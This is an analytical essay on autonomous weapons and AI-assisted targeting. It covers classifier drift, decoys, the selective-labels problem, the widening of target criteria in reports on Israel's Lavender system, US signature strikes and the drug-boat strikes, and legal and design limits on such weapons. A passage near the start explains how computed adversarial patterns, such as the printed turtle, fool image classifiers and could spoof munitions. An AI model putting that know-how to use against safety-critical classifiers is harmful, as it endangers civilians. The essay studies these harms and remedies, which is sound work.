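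Other associations could be more dangerous. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026) asked models to invent profiles of people in a war, and Llama made almost all the Palestinians female and almost all the Israelis male. The study suggests that Llama links women with civilian vulnerability and men with combat. Inventing profiles is very different from choosing targets, but if an image classifier learned the same link, being male would become a proxy feature for being a fighter without anyone specifying it.

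*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that, in simulated conflicts, the choice of language model to plan attacks predicted the legal and moral risk of the targeting better than any other factor it examined.

### Decoys and calculated camouflage

The laws of war allow armies to deceive each other with decoys and camouflage, so a weapon's designers have to expect both. A decoy copies the features in the target profile without the threat they are meant to indicate. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A strike on a decoy may kill a family if the decoy stands beside their farmhouse rather than in an empty field.

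Someone who can study the classifier can calculate a pattern that changes its output. For *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Anish Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle with such a pattern on its surface. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle from most angles, although any person would see a turtle. An army could use the same method to hide a launcher from enemy munitions. It could also make those munitions classify a bus as a launcher, then blame the enemy for the deaths.

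Athalye's team had full access to the network they were fooling, which an enemy normally wouldn't. But an enemy that recovers an unexploded munition may be able to extract its software. The ICRC argues that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. That seems right, since nobody in a peacetime test is seriously trying to make the weapon fail.

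Ordinary camouflage already works well against automatic targeting. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told a reporter for Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks the technology works better in large offensives against unhidden targets.

### Weapons that keep learning

A weapon that updates its own classifier in flight might keep up with some of these changes. It could do this by treating its confident matches as new training examples. Suppose its threshold is 0.9 and it scores a mobile crane at 0.91 as a launcher. It adds the picture to its examples of launchers and adjusts its rule. A second crane, which would have scored 0.88 an hour earlier, now scores 0.92, and the weapon strikes it. Each mistake makes the next one more likely, and if the weapon shares its updates with other weapons,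 they will start to select cranes too.

Users couldn't predict what would trigger such a weapon, so the ICRC considers it likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make any use of it unlawful. The ICRC raises a similar concern about complex swarms, whose combined behaviour people can only describe in probabilities.

Updating can also make a classifier more accurate. In *Tent* (2021), Dequan Wang and colleagues let a network adjust parts of itself to unlabelled photographs that they had degraded with effects such as blur and fog. Its error rate fell from about 60 to 44 per cent. A weapon that adjusted only for fog, within tested limits, might still be predictable enough under the ICRC's reasoning, but a weapon that could learn new kinds of target would not be.

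It is safer to update the classifier between missions, retest it, and then freeze it before release. The weapon is still exposed to changes during the flight, but a short flight limits how much can change.

### Why drift is hard to notice

A targeting classifier's mistakes are harder to detect than a spam filter's, which users soon notice because they can still read the messages it wrongly blocked. A munition that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher destroys both the lorry and its own camera. Any pictures it sent back before impact contain the same features that produced the match, so an analyst who reviews them may well see a launcher too. Better evidence, such as whether there are missile parts in the wreckage, is often behind enemy lines.

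There is even less evidence about the objects the munition passed over. If it classifies a launcher as a lorry, nobody will know unless the launcher fires later. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because people learn the truth only about the cases the system acted on. With these weapons, they often don't learn it even about those.

The weapon's confidence isn't a reliable warning, as the Air Force's program showed. Shaya also tested a network whose library covered most vehicles at the angle of attack but lacked images of a few from that angle. When the nearest training images of those few were 45 degrees away, the network identified only 9 per cent of the test images of them correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as vehicles that the library did cover at that angle. It identified 68.6 per cent of the covered vehicles correctly, so users could easily think it was working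 well.

Even with honest records, drift takes time to detect. Suppose the share of correct strikes has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent. Investigators would need reliable findings on about 70 strikes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If they can establish the truth about only one strike in five, the army will have carried out about 350 by then, and about 70 of those will have hit the wrong thing. These figures assume that the strikes they can investigate are typical of the rest.

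### A school in an outdated record

A stored description can become wrong even when no machine learning is involved. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure. People, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target.

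The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guards compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The American record still described the site as military, which had been accurate before the school was separated from the base.

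The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst wrote in 2019 that the site had changed. The remark was in a software tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database, and it never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the same building several more times without updating the record.

Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the targeting system also flagged records as old and in need of checking, and that commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first. That order made sense if buildings rarely change, but it left the school's record unchecked.

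Staff also used Maven, and some reportedly expected it to catch outdated intelligence. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. Former officials who spoke to Semafor for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. The Pentagon still hadn't released its investigation in October 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to wait until after the midterms at the earliest.

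An autonomous weapon with the same record would have had the same problem, and a more accurate missile would still have hit the school. But better software could also have helped. The school had a website, and the Los Angeles Times reports that some targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps will flag such conflicts for people to review. These checks would only have to compare two records, without judging military advantage, but someone would need time to review the result.

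### How well the remedies work

Engineers can greatly improve a classifier by retraining it on recent images. In Shaya's experiments, networks trained only on images taken at 15 degrees identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles at 60 degrees. When half of a vehicle's 230 training images came from 60 degrees, accuracy rose to 68.6 per cent. But the networks became worse at identifying vehicles without such images, which accounts for the 9 per cent figure. Retraining on the enemy's newest launcher could therefore make the weapon worse at recognising an ambulance if nobody had collected new images of it.

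The new images also need labels. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes methods that try to adapt a classifier to a new sensor or angle, for instance by training it to represent images from the old and new conditions in similar ways. This is difficult because the change can also remove some useful information and make different vehicles look more alike.

A weapon can also be designed not to act on unfamiliar or uncertain inputs. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv measured how many inputs a network has to decline to reach a chosen error rate. By letting a network decline about 40 per cent of ImageNet pictures, they could guarantee, with 99.9 per cent probability, that its five best guesses would include the right answer for 98 per cent of the rest. Declining two targets in five would be acceptable in many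 attacks, and the rules on doubt also favour holding fire. But the guarantee holds only if new pictures resemble those used to set the cut-off, so it is weakest once drift has begun.

Shaya suggests a simpler rule for radar. The aircraft knows its own viewing angle, so software can compare it with the nearest angle in the library for each possible vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. A munition with no analyst would have to hold fire. The rule should prevent many of the confident mistakes, although Shaya didn't measure how many. It wouldn't help with the launchers under canvas, because they look entirely familiar.

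Monitoring can sometimes detect a change without any new labels. Suppose a classifier detects 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 2 per cent of other vehicles for them. If launchers make up a share *π* of the vehicles, the share it flags is

*q* = 0.95*π* + 0.02(1 − *π*)

which gives *π* = (*q* − 0.02)/0.93. If it flags 3.9 per cent of vehicles, launchers make up about 2 per cent. If it flags 20.6 per cent, they make up 20 per cent. Zachary Lipton and colleagues developed this idea in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), and it works well as long as only the mixture of vehicles has changed.

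If launchers still make up 2 per cent of vehicles but fog has raised the false-positive rate from 2 to 20 per cent, the classifier flags 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98, or 21.5 per cent, of vehicles. The monitor would detect a real change, but the formula would imply that 21 per cent of vehicles are launchers, mistaking the extra false positives for extra launchers. A commander who trusted that estimate would expect more than nine in ten matches to be correct, when in fact about one in eleven would be.

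To tell the two situations apart, someone has to find out what a sample of the vehicles really are. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armies should assess AI targeting systems under the conditions in which they use them. For an autonomous munition, this could mean flying it over the current front without a warhead and recording what it would have struck and what it would have passed over. Analysts could then check a random sample of each with a better camera or a second drone. Because the munition would not have struck anything, the vehicles would still be there to check and its mistakes would have harmed nobody. Such flights would have to continue for as long as the weapon was in service, and they would still miss a disguise that fooled the analysts too.

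## How people widen the criteria

A classifier could pass every test flight and still select far more people the following month, even with no change to the program itself. This could happen if people lowered its threshold, redefined its target category, or lengthened the list of things that count as suspicious.

### Loosening a criterion without retraining

Imagine a program that scores the men in a district from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known fighters. Suppose the truth about each man later comes out:

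| Score | Men | Fighters among them |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 80–89 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 70–79 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at 90, the program lists 1,000 men, and 90 per cent of them are fighters. If commanders run short of targets and lower the threshold to 80, the list grows to 3,000, but only 63 per cent are fighters, because half of the 2,000 added men are not fighters. At 70, the list has 8,000 names and 36 per cent are fighters. The 90 per cent figure in the original test report would still be correct for a threshold of 90.

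Redefining the category can do as much harm while seeming to improve the program. Of the 3,000 men who score 80 or more, 1,100 aren't fighters. Suppose 600 of those are policemen who work for the same authorities as the fighters. If headquarters counts policemen as fighters, the recorded accuracy rises from 63 to 83 per cent, although the army would attack the same men.

Adding indicators widens the criterion if any one of them is enough to make someone a target. Suppose each indicator, such as carrying two phones, wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilians. Ten unrelated indicators would together flag 9.6 per cent of civilians (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Analysts have a reason to keep adding indicators, because an attack by a fighter they missed will be widely known, while hardly anyone checks whether a man who was killed had been targeted by mistake.

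People can widen the criteria most easily where the category has no clear boundary. Domestic law determines who belongs to a state's army, but as the Reiss Center on Law and Security points out, nothing equivalent exists for a rebel group, so governments have to decide which signs of membership count.

### What +972 reported about Lavender

The fullest account of an army loosening its criteria in these ways is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Lavender, the program they described, is a decision-support system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers then approved them as targets, and aircraft bombed them.

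According to these officers, the army widened its definition of a "human target" before anyone relied on Lavender. In earlier wars the term meant a senior commander whom the army might kill at home even with civilians around him, and officers investigated each one at length. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. It then covered tens of thousands of people, including junior members whom Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked. Officers could not investigate so many people individually, so they turned to Lavender.

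Lavender reportedly gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It had learned from data about known members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends such a machine without naming Lavender. The book's suggested indicators include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The commander wanted "hundreds and thousands" of indicators. People would choose them at first, and the machine would later find them itself. Each indicator is a checkable fact, but people who have fled their homes in a war also change phones and addresses.

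The developers used a method called positive-unlabelled learning, according to Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender. Such a program learns from confirmed members and a mass of people whose status nobody has established, so it needs no confirmed civilians. In the standard version, it first estimates how likely someone with given characteristics is to be on the list of known members. Dividing by *c*, the share of all members who are already on that list, gives the probability that he is a member:

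*P*(member) = *P*(on the list) / *c*

This works only if the known members are typical of the rest, and it requires an estimate of the group's size. Suppose the list has 5,000 names and a man's estimated chance of being on it is 0.1. If the group has 25,000 members, *c* is 0.2 and the probability that he is a member is 50 per cent. If it has 10,000, *c* is 0.5 and the probability is 20 per cent. An army that overestimates its enemy's numbers would therefore overestimate the probability that each suspect is a member. Outsiders don't know how the Israeli military calculated its scores, so it may have handled this differently.

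Abraham reports that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak the program marked 37,000 people, so an error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 wrong names.

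The real number could be higher, because Hamas also ran Gaza's ministries and police, and many more people were affiliated with Hamas than belonged to its military wing. One officer described the 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, so it isn't clear which standard the checkers applied. They also checked the program at one time and presumably at one threshold, so their figure would not apply after someone lowered the threshold.

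A senior officer whom Abraham calls B said that on days without enough high-scoring targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept shouting for more targets. He also said that the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that the program then flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who helped the Hamas government but hardly endangered soldiers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. Including them would train the program to look for civilians' patterns of communication, much as mislabelled cranes had trained a classifier to select cranes.

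Human review did little to correct this. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly listening to check that the voice was a man's, because the military wings had no women in them. This check could catch a mistake only if the person was female. It could not catch cases where a militant had handed his phone to a son, a brother or another man, which B. said accounted for most of the program's mistakes.

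Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, so that aircraft could bomb it. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Two sources said the army initially allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. A fixed allowance like this prevents the case-by-case weighing that proportionality requires.

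The officers' accounts differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while others dated the general approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war and described wider use after that. Not all of the officers condemned the system; B., for one, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

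### The Israeli military's denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejected the account and denied having a kill list. It told +972 that its programs were only "auxiliary tools" for officers. It said an analyst had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful under Israeli directives and international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a further statement in which the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". The Washington Times (2024) quotes a broader denial, that the military doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

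The military and the officers agree that the military used Lavender to handle information about suspected militants. They disagree about whether it made predictions and whether analysts really checked them. The military's statements about checking mostly describe the procedure it required, while the officers described what they did. The directives may therefore have required an independent examination that some units reduced to 20 seconds.

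The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, that people made the final decisions, and that the military had used the machine in May 2021. He didn't name Lavender, but his lecture is evidence, independent of the unnamed officers, that the military has used that kind of system.

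Of the investigation's claims, the one about looser limits on civilian deaths has the most support from later evidence. NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, as saying that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. In December 2024, The New York Times reported a limit of 20. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but insisted they were lawful.

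Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. In 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *Naza*, a film in which soldiers describe the army's methods. The film adds testimony, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because Abraham also wrote the original investigation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. The claim that officers lowered the threshold to meet demand still rests mainly on B.'s account, and only the system's records could show how often they did.

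Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. This is an interpretation, not new evidence about Lavender, but it describes a real danger. An officer can defend selecting a person with a score of 85 by pointing to the score, and a reviewer would have to ask separately who decided that 85 was enough.

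If the officers' account is accurate, it weakens the assumption that a person's approval keeps a system to its criteria. A machine could have checked for a male voice just as well, so making these strikes autonomous might have changed little about who died. The account is less relevant to a munition that attacks radars, because its profile doesn't rate people. But someone could widen that profile too, for example by adding a type of radar that civilian airports also use, and no officer would be present at the moment of attack who might object.

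### Signature strikes and "military-aged males"

The United States used behaviour as a criterion for drone strikes long before Lavender. From about 2008 it carried out these signature strikes in Pakistan, and later in Yemen, without necessarily knowing the names of the people it attacked.

Whether a signature strike is lawful depends on the signature. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), Heller assessed whether reported signatures would establish that someone was a lawful target in an armed conflict. He thought that transporting weapons for the enemy or handling explosives could be adequate, but that being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity or associating with known militants was not. This seems right, because many civilians, such as local shopkeepers and militants' cousins, also fit the inadequate signatures.

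In March 2011 a drone strike at Datta Khel, in north-western Pakistan, killed about forty people. Pakistani officials and survivors said that most were civilians at a tribal council about a mining dispute. American officials maintained that the dead were militants. Both accounts are consistent with a large meeting of men, some of them armed.

"Military-aged male" is an especially weak indicator because it covers a large share of any population. In 2012 the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the US government counted all military-aged males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The White House denied in 2013 that it treated all such men near a target as combatants. The reported rule was for counting the dead, not choosing targets, but it could still affect future choices, because counting almost every dead man as a militant would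 make a bad signature look accurate.

The US Department of Defense's current manual on the law of war accepts that age and sex can be relevant, but it treats being a military-aged male, without further information, as "speculative and insufficient" to make someone a target. The manual doesn't specify how much further information is enough, so an analyst could add "near a suspected compound" and still have very little evidence. The CIA, which ran much of the campaign in Pakistan, is not part of the department.

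People can also widen a category during a single operation by changing how they describe what they see. In February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone followed three vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Analysts watching the video reported possible children, but later messages described them as adolescents. Helicopters then attacked, killing 15 or 16 people by the American count and 23, including two small boys, by the village elders' count. An American investigation criticised the Predator crew's reporting as inaccurate. A machine that estimated each passenger's age might have kept the children in the record, but only if its designers had given it a category for them.

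Abreu, Delpuech and Layan (2024) call Lavender a blueprint for signature drone strikes in Gaza. They report that at least 18 journalists were killed or injured in alleged drone strikes there, four of whom were wearing press vests. The vests should have counted as evidence against attacking the people wearing them. But we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the operators missed the vests, ignored them or chose these people for another reason.

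### The strikes on alleged drug boats

A government can also widen its range of targets by declaring a new enemy. Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. People chose these targets, not autonomous weapons. After a strike on 30 November 2026 that killed six people, CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* put the death toll at 246 or more. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, count three more deaths and at least 81 destroyed vessels.

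The Trump administration's legal case for the strikes rests on how it classifies drug cartels. It has designated several as foreign terrorist organisations, says that the United States is in an armed conflict with them, and defends the strikes as lawful self-defence. Under American law, the designation allows financial sanctions and some prosecutions but doesn't by itself authorise killing anyone, so the case depends mostly on the claim of an armed conflict.

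After a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said officials had told her they didn't need to identify the people on a boat, only to connect the boat to a designated group or an affiliate. If her account is right, the target category covers anyone on board, whatever that person does for the group.

Southern Command, the American headquarters for Latin America, said that intelligence had "revealed the vessel's active involvement in narco-trafficking" before the November strike. It didn't publish that intelligence or identify the dead. Even if everything it said was true, it had described smuggling rather than an attack. Most lawyers would recognise an armed conflict with a non-state group only if the group is organised and the fighting is sustained. Outside an armed conflict, the stricter rules of law enforcement apply.

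*Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that even in an armed conflict, carrying cocaine for money would remove a civilian's protection from attack only if it were closely linked to the hostilities. On the usual view, helping to fund a cartel is not a close enough link. The drug traffickers on the American list in Afghanistan at least had reported links to an insurgency that was fighting American troops.

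The Rio Times' *US Strike Kills Six on Caribbean Boat* (2026) reports that Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes were unlawful and "plausibly constitute crimes against humanity". Saul is an independent expert whose conclusions don't bind the United States. The Pentagon's inspector general said in May that he would review whether the military had followed its own targeting procedure, but CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reports that he will not examine whether the strikes were legal. He could therefore find that staff applied the category correctly without assessing the category itself.

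Two lawsuits have brought the dispute to American courts. The families of two Trinidadian men sued in January 2026 over an October 2025 strike. Ecuadorian fishermen sued in November 2026 over an alleged drone attack that March on their boat, which severely burned two of the 17 crew. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband.

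There is a further dispute about the first strike. Two survivors were trying to climb back onto their boat when American forces hit it again. The Defense Department says they may still have been in the fight. Additional Protocol I protects shipwrecked people who commit no hostile act, so even a government entitled to treat the men as fighters would need evidence that they were still fighting.

An autonomous weapon could easily apply part of the boat criterion. Its target profile might be an open boat with several outboard engines, moving fast along a known smuggling route. Radar and cameras could check each of these conditions, but some fishing boats and boats carrying migrants would probably meet them too. Better sensors could reduce those mistakes, but if Saul is right, the killings would be unlawful even if the weapon recognised smugglers perfectly.

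### Profiles built on ethnicity or opinion

People may also intend to attack the wrong targets from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that autonomous weapons could be an effective way to wipe out an ethnic group, or followers of a religion who can be recognised by sight. In *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film he helped make in 2017, tiny drones kill students who have shared a political video.

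Parts of such a system already exist in surveillance. In 2020 the Washington Post reported on a Huawei document describing a 2018 test of face recognition software that could raise an alarm when it detected a Uyghur, a member of a mostly Muslim minority in China. Huawei said it was only a test. Ethnicity isn't reliably visible in a face, so the software would make many mistakes, but a government that wanted to destroy a group might not care. If it gave almost no weight to wrongful strikes, the formula would put the threshold close to zero.

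Opinions are easier to find in text than in faces. In 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. One intelligence source told the Guardian that the unit's existing tools could track human rights activists as well as help prevent attacks. The source was talking about surveillance and didn't describe choosing people to kill.

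Locating someone is a separate task from choosing whom to pursue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a classified Israeli AI platform that searches data from street cameras, payment systems and other sources for clues to the movements of Iranian leaders. People had chosen to pursue those leaders. The same tools could find a dissident if someone supplied his name, and the problem would then be that they recognised him correctly.

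IHL implicitly rules out most such profiles. Neither ethnicity nor opinion makes anyone a combatant or a direct participant in hostilities, so attacking civilians chosen on these grounds violates the principle of distinction, and doing so deliberately is a war crime. The Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I also prohibit adverse treatment based on characteristics such as race, religion and political opinion. However, many of those rules mainly protect people already in a party's power, such as prisoners, so they apply less clearly to targeting.

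Suppose instead that a profile selects only uniformed enemy soldiers of one ethnic group. Each victim would be a lawful target by status, so the rule of distinction alone wouldn't forbid the attack. The Genocide Convention might, since it protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups and isn't limited to civilians. Genocide requires an intent to destroy the group in whole or in part, which prosecutors often struggle to prove. A stored profile that named the group could be unusually direct evidence of that intent.

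The Genocide Convention doesn't cover political groups, but killing people for their opinions can still be a crime against humanity, as murder or persecution, if it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Human rights law also forbids arbitrary killing and discrimination on grounds that include race and political opinion. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the ban on arbitrary killing still applies in war, although international humanitarian law then largely determines what counts as arbitrary. The United States and Israel have disputed how far their human rights treaties apply to military operations abroad.

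A government planning to kill members of an ethnic group could avoid naming the group in its targeting criteria. It could use district, dialect or phone call patterns instead of ethnicity and describe the result as a profile of militants. An inspector who read only the list of features might find nothing unlawful, so the inspector would also have to test whom the profile selected.

Russell also worries that a few people could kill very many. A massacre with rifles needs many participants, some of whom may refuse, warn the victims or testify afterwards. That need is weak protection, since the organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda found huge numbers of willing killers. But much of what the public knows about Lavender came from six officers who had used AI-generated targets and chose to talk. If a weapon needed no such officers, fewer people would be able to reveal how it was used.

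## Limits that would hold a weapon to its criteria

Suppose an army wants a munition to strike only enemy air-defence radars. It worries that the munition will strike something else, and that its own officers will widen the criterion when they run short of targets. Engineers can build limits into the munition, commanders can restrict where and for how long they use it, and lawyers can insist on reviewing changes. Most of these measures address only one of these worries.

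### Limits built into the weapon

A closed signature library is one the munition can't add entries to. This rules out learned shortcuts, but the library may still match a radar in civilian hands, and an officer can add entries later. Enemy crews can also change the signals of many modern radars through software. The munition would then ignore those radars, which endangers no civilians, but its users may respond by accepting looser matches, which could include civilian transmitters.

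A closed library of signatures suits few targets, because no list of signatures separates an army's fuel tanker from anyone else's. For most vehicles, designers need a trained classifier, and the closest they can get to a closed library is to freeze the classifier before release. Freezing prevents it from learning in flight to classify cranes as launchers, but also preserves any bad rule it learned in training. An army also has to choose between keeping an old version that becomes less accurate as conditions change and retraining often, which means testing a new classifier each time.

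A second sensor can catch some of the first sensor's mistakes, especially if it checks the feature that defines the target. In the area with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the camera made 19 correct matches and about 20 wrongful ones. Suppose the weapon also has a radar that looks for launch tubes and confirms 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. If the radar's mistakes are independent of the camera's, the weapon makes about 17 correct matches and one wrongful one, so 95 per cent are correct. But if the radar also mistakes half of the camera's wrongful matches for launchers, perhaps because they are cranes with long metal booms, about 10 wrongful matches remain and only 64 per cent are correct. The two sensors should therefore measure features that are unlikely to mislead both at once. Even then, neither would detect that friendly troops had captured the launcher.

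A weapon can also keep scoring its target during the dive and turn away if the confidence score falls. This helps when it has started to follow a combine harvester by mistake, but not when a wrong identification keeps a high score, or when the weapon has correctly identified a tank that is a monument.

Designers also have to decide how many high-scoring images should trigger a strike. If a tractor has a 1 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold in any one image, and a single high score triggers a strike, 30 independent images give a 26 per cent chance of a strike. Successive images resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but requiring several high scores is safer. A munition that turns away still carries a warhead, so someone also has to choose where it can come down.

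### Limits on where and when people use it

In 2023 the CCW's expert group concluded that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. The ICRC wants to make such limits binding and add others, including effective human supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

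Limits on area and time reduce the number of objects the weapon encounters. Suppose a munition examines five new civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and mistakes 2 per cent of them for launchers. Over 20 square kilometres and two hours, it examines 200 and wrongly matches four. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to one. The share of its matches that are correct may not improve, though, because it will also find fewer launchers. A shorter mission also gives the commander's information less time to go out of date. Nobody has settled how short the mission must be. Sari cites a 2021 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI that left open how long an assessment made before activation remains valid.

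A cap on the number of strikes can work as a test. If only half of a weapon's matches are correct, the chance that five strikes in a row all hit launchers is 1 in 32. A commander who releases five munitions and checks the results before sending fifty more would therefore almost certainly discover the problem, if he can find out what the five hit.

Excluding civilians from the area is the strongest of these limits, because a weapon that mistakenly matches a target to its criteria will then usually destroy nothing civilian. It doesn't protect friendly forces, such as the Tornado crew. It also depends on people being honest about who is there. An army might order civilians out of a district and then treat anyone who stays as hostile, although civilians who stay keep their legal protection.

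Supervisors can notice things that the target profile leaves out, such as an ambulance beside a radar, and they can recall the weapon after a ceasefire. But they need time to do so, and if one person supervises 50 munitions that each find a match every ten minutes, that person has 12 seconds per match. Supervisors also need a communications link, which the enemy may jam. A munition that continues after losing contact is no longer supervised. Aborting is safer for nearby civilians, but buyers are unlikely to want a weapon that jamming can defeat.

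### Reviews and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can catch a badly written target profile, such as one that includes civilian airport radars, before anyone uses it. But the reviewer can't assess a particular future release of the weapon. Each state also reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

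It is hard to say when changed software makes a weapon "new". A 2006 ICRC guide covers weapons that an army modifies after they pass review. Requiring a review after each software change would catch a retraining that altered the classifier's behaviour but not its test score. It might not catch a commander lowering the threshold, because that changes only a setting, though it can widen the weapon's range of targets just as much.

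It would be better to review any change that alters what the weapon selects. An army could keep a fixed set of difficult cases, such as cranes, ambulances and harvesters, and run the weapon's software on them after every change to the code or settings. If the software classified any of them differently, lawyers would have to review the weapon again. This test would miss changes in the enemy's behaviour, so the army would also need regular test flights and monitoring to detect drift.

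The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its military reviews weapons under its own rules. For autonomous weapons, the main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari, writing in 2026, still cites the January 2023 edition.

Under that edition, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles are largely exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets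 come to "substantially differ" from those that officials approved.

That last rule addresses the widening of criteria more directly than Article 36 does, but the Pentagon decides what "substantially" means. The directive doesn't confine weapons to any class of target or prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. It is also a policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite the rules it has to follow.

### A person at each strike, or a narrower set of targets

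Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that no single standard of control suits every weapon. They distinguish five levels:

- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects a target, but a person must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
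- L5: a program selects and engages targets without further human involvement.

Only weapons at L4 and L5 are autonomous under the usual definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require L1 or L2 by default and let states agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules that account for the mission, the place and how the weapon works. L3 might be enough for planned attacks on mapped targets, or where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. L4 might be acceptable for defending places and vehicles with people in them, as Phalanx does. They would never accept L5, and they treat loitering, learned decision-making and swarming as reasons for more human control.

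They also reject a Dutch approach in which commanders exercise control mainly while planning an attack. They object that this does little to control strikes on targets the weapon finds later, and finding such targets is the purpose of a searching munition.

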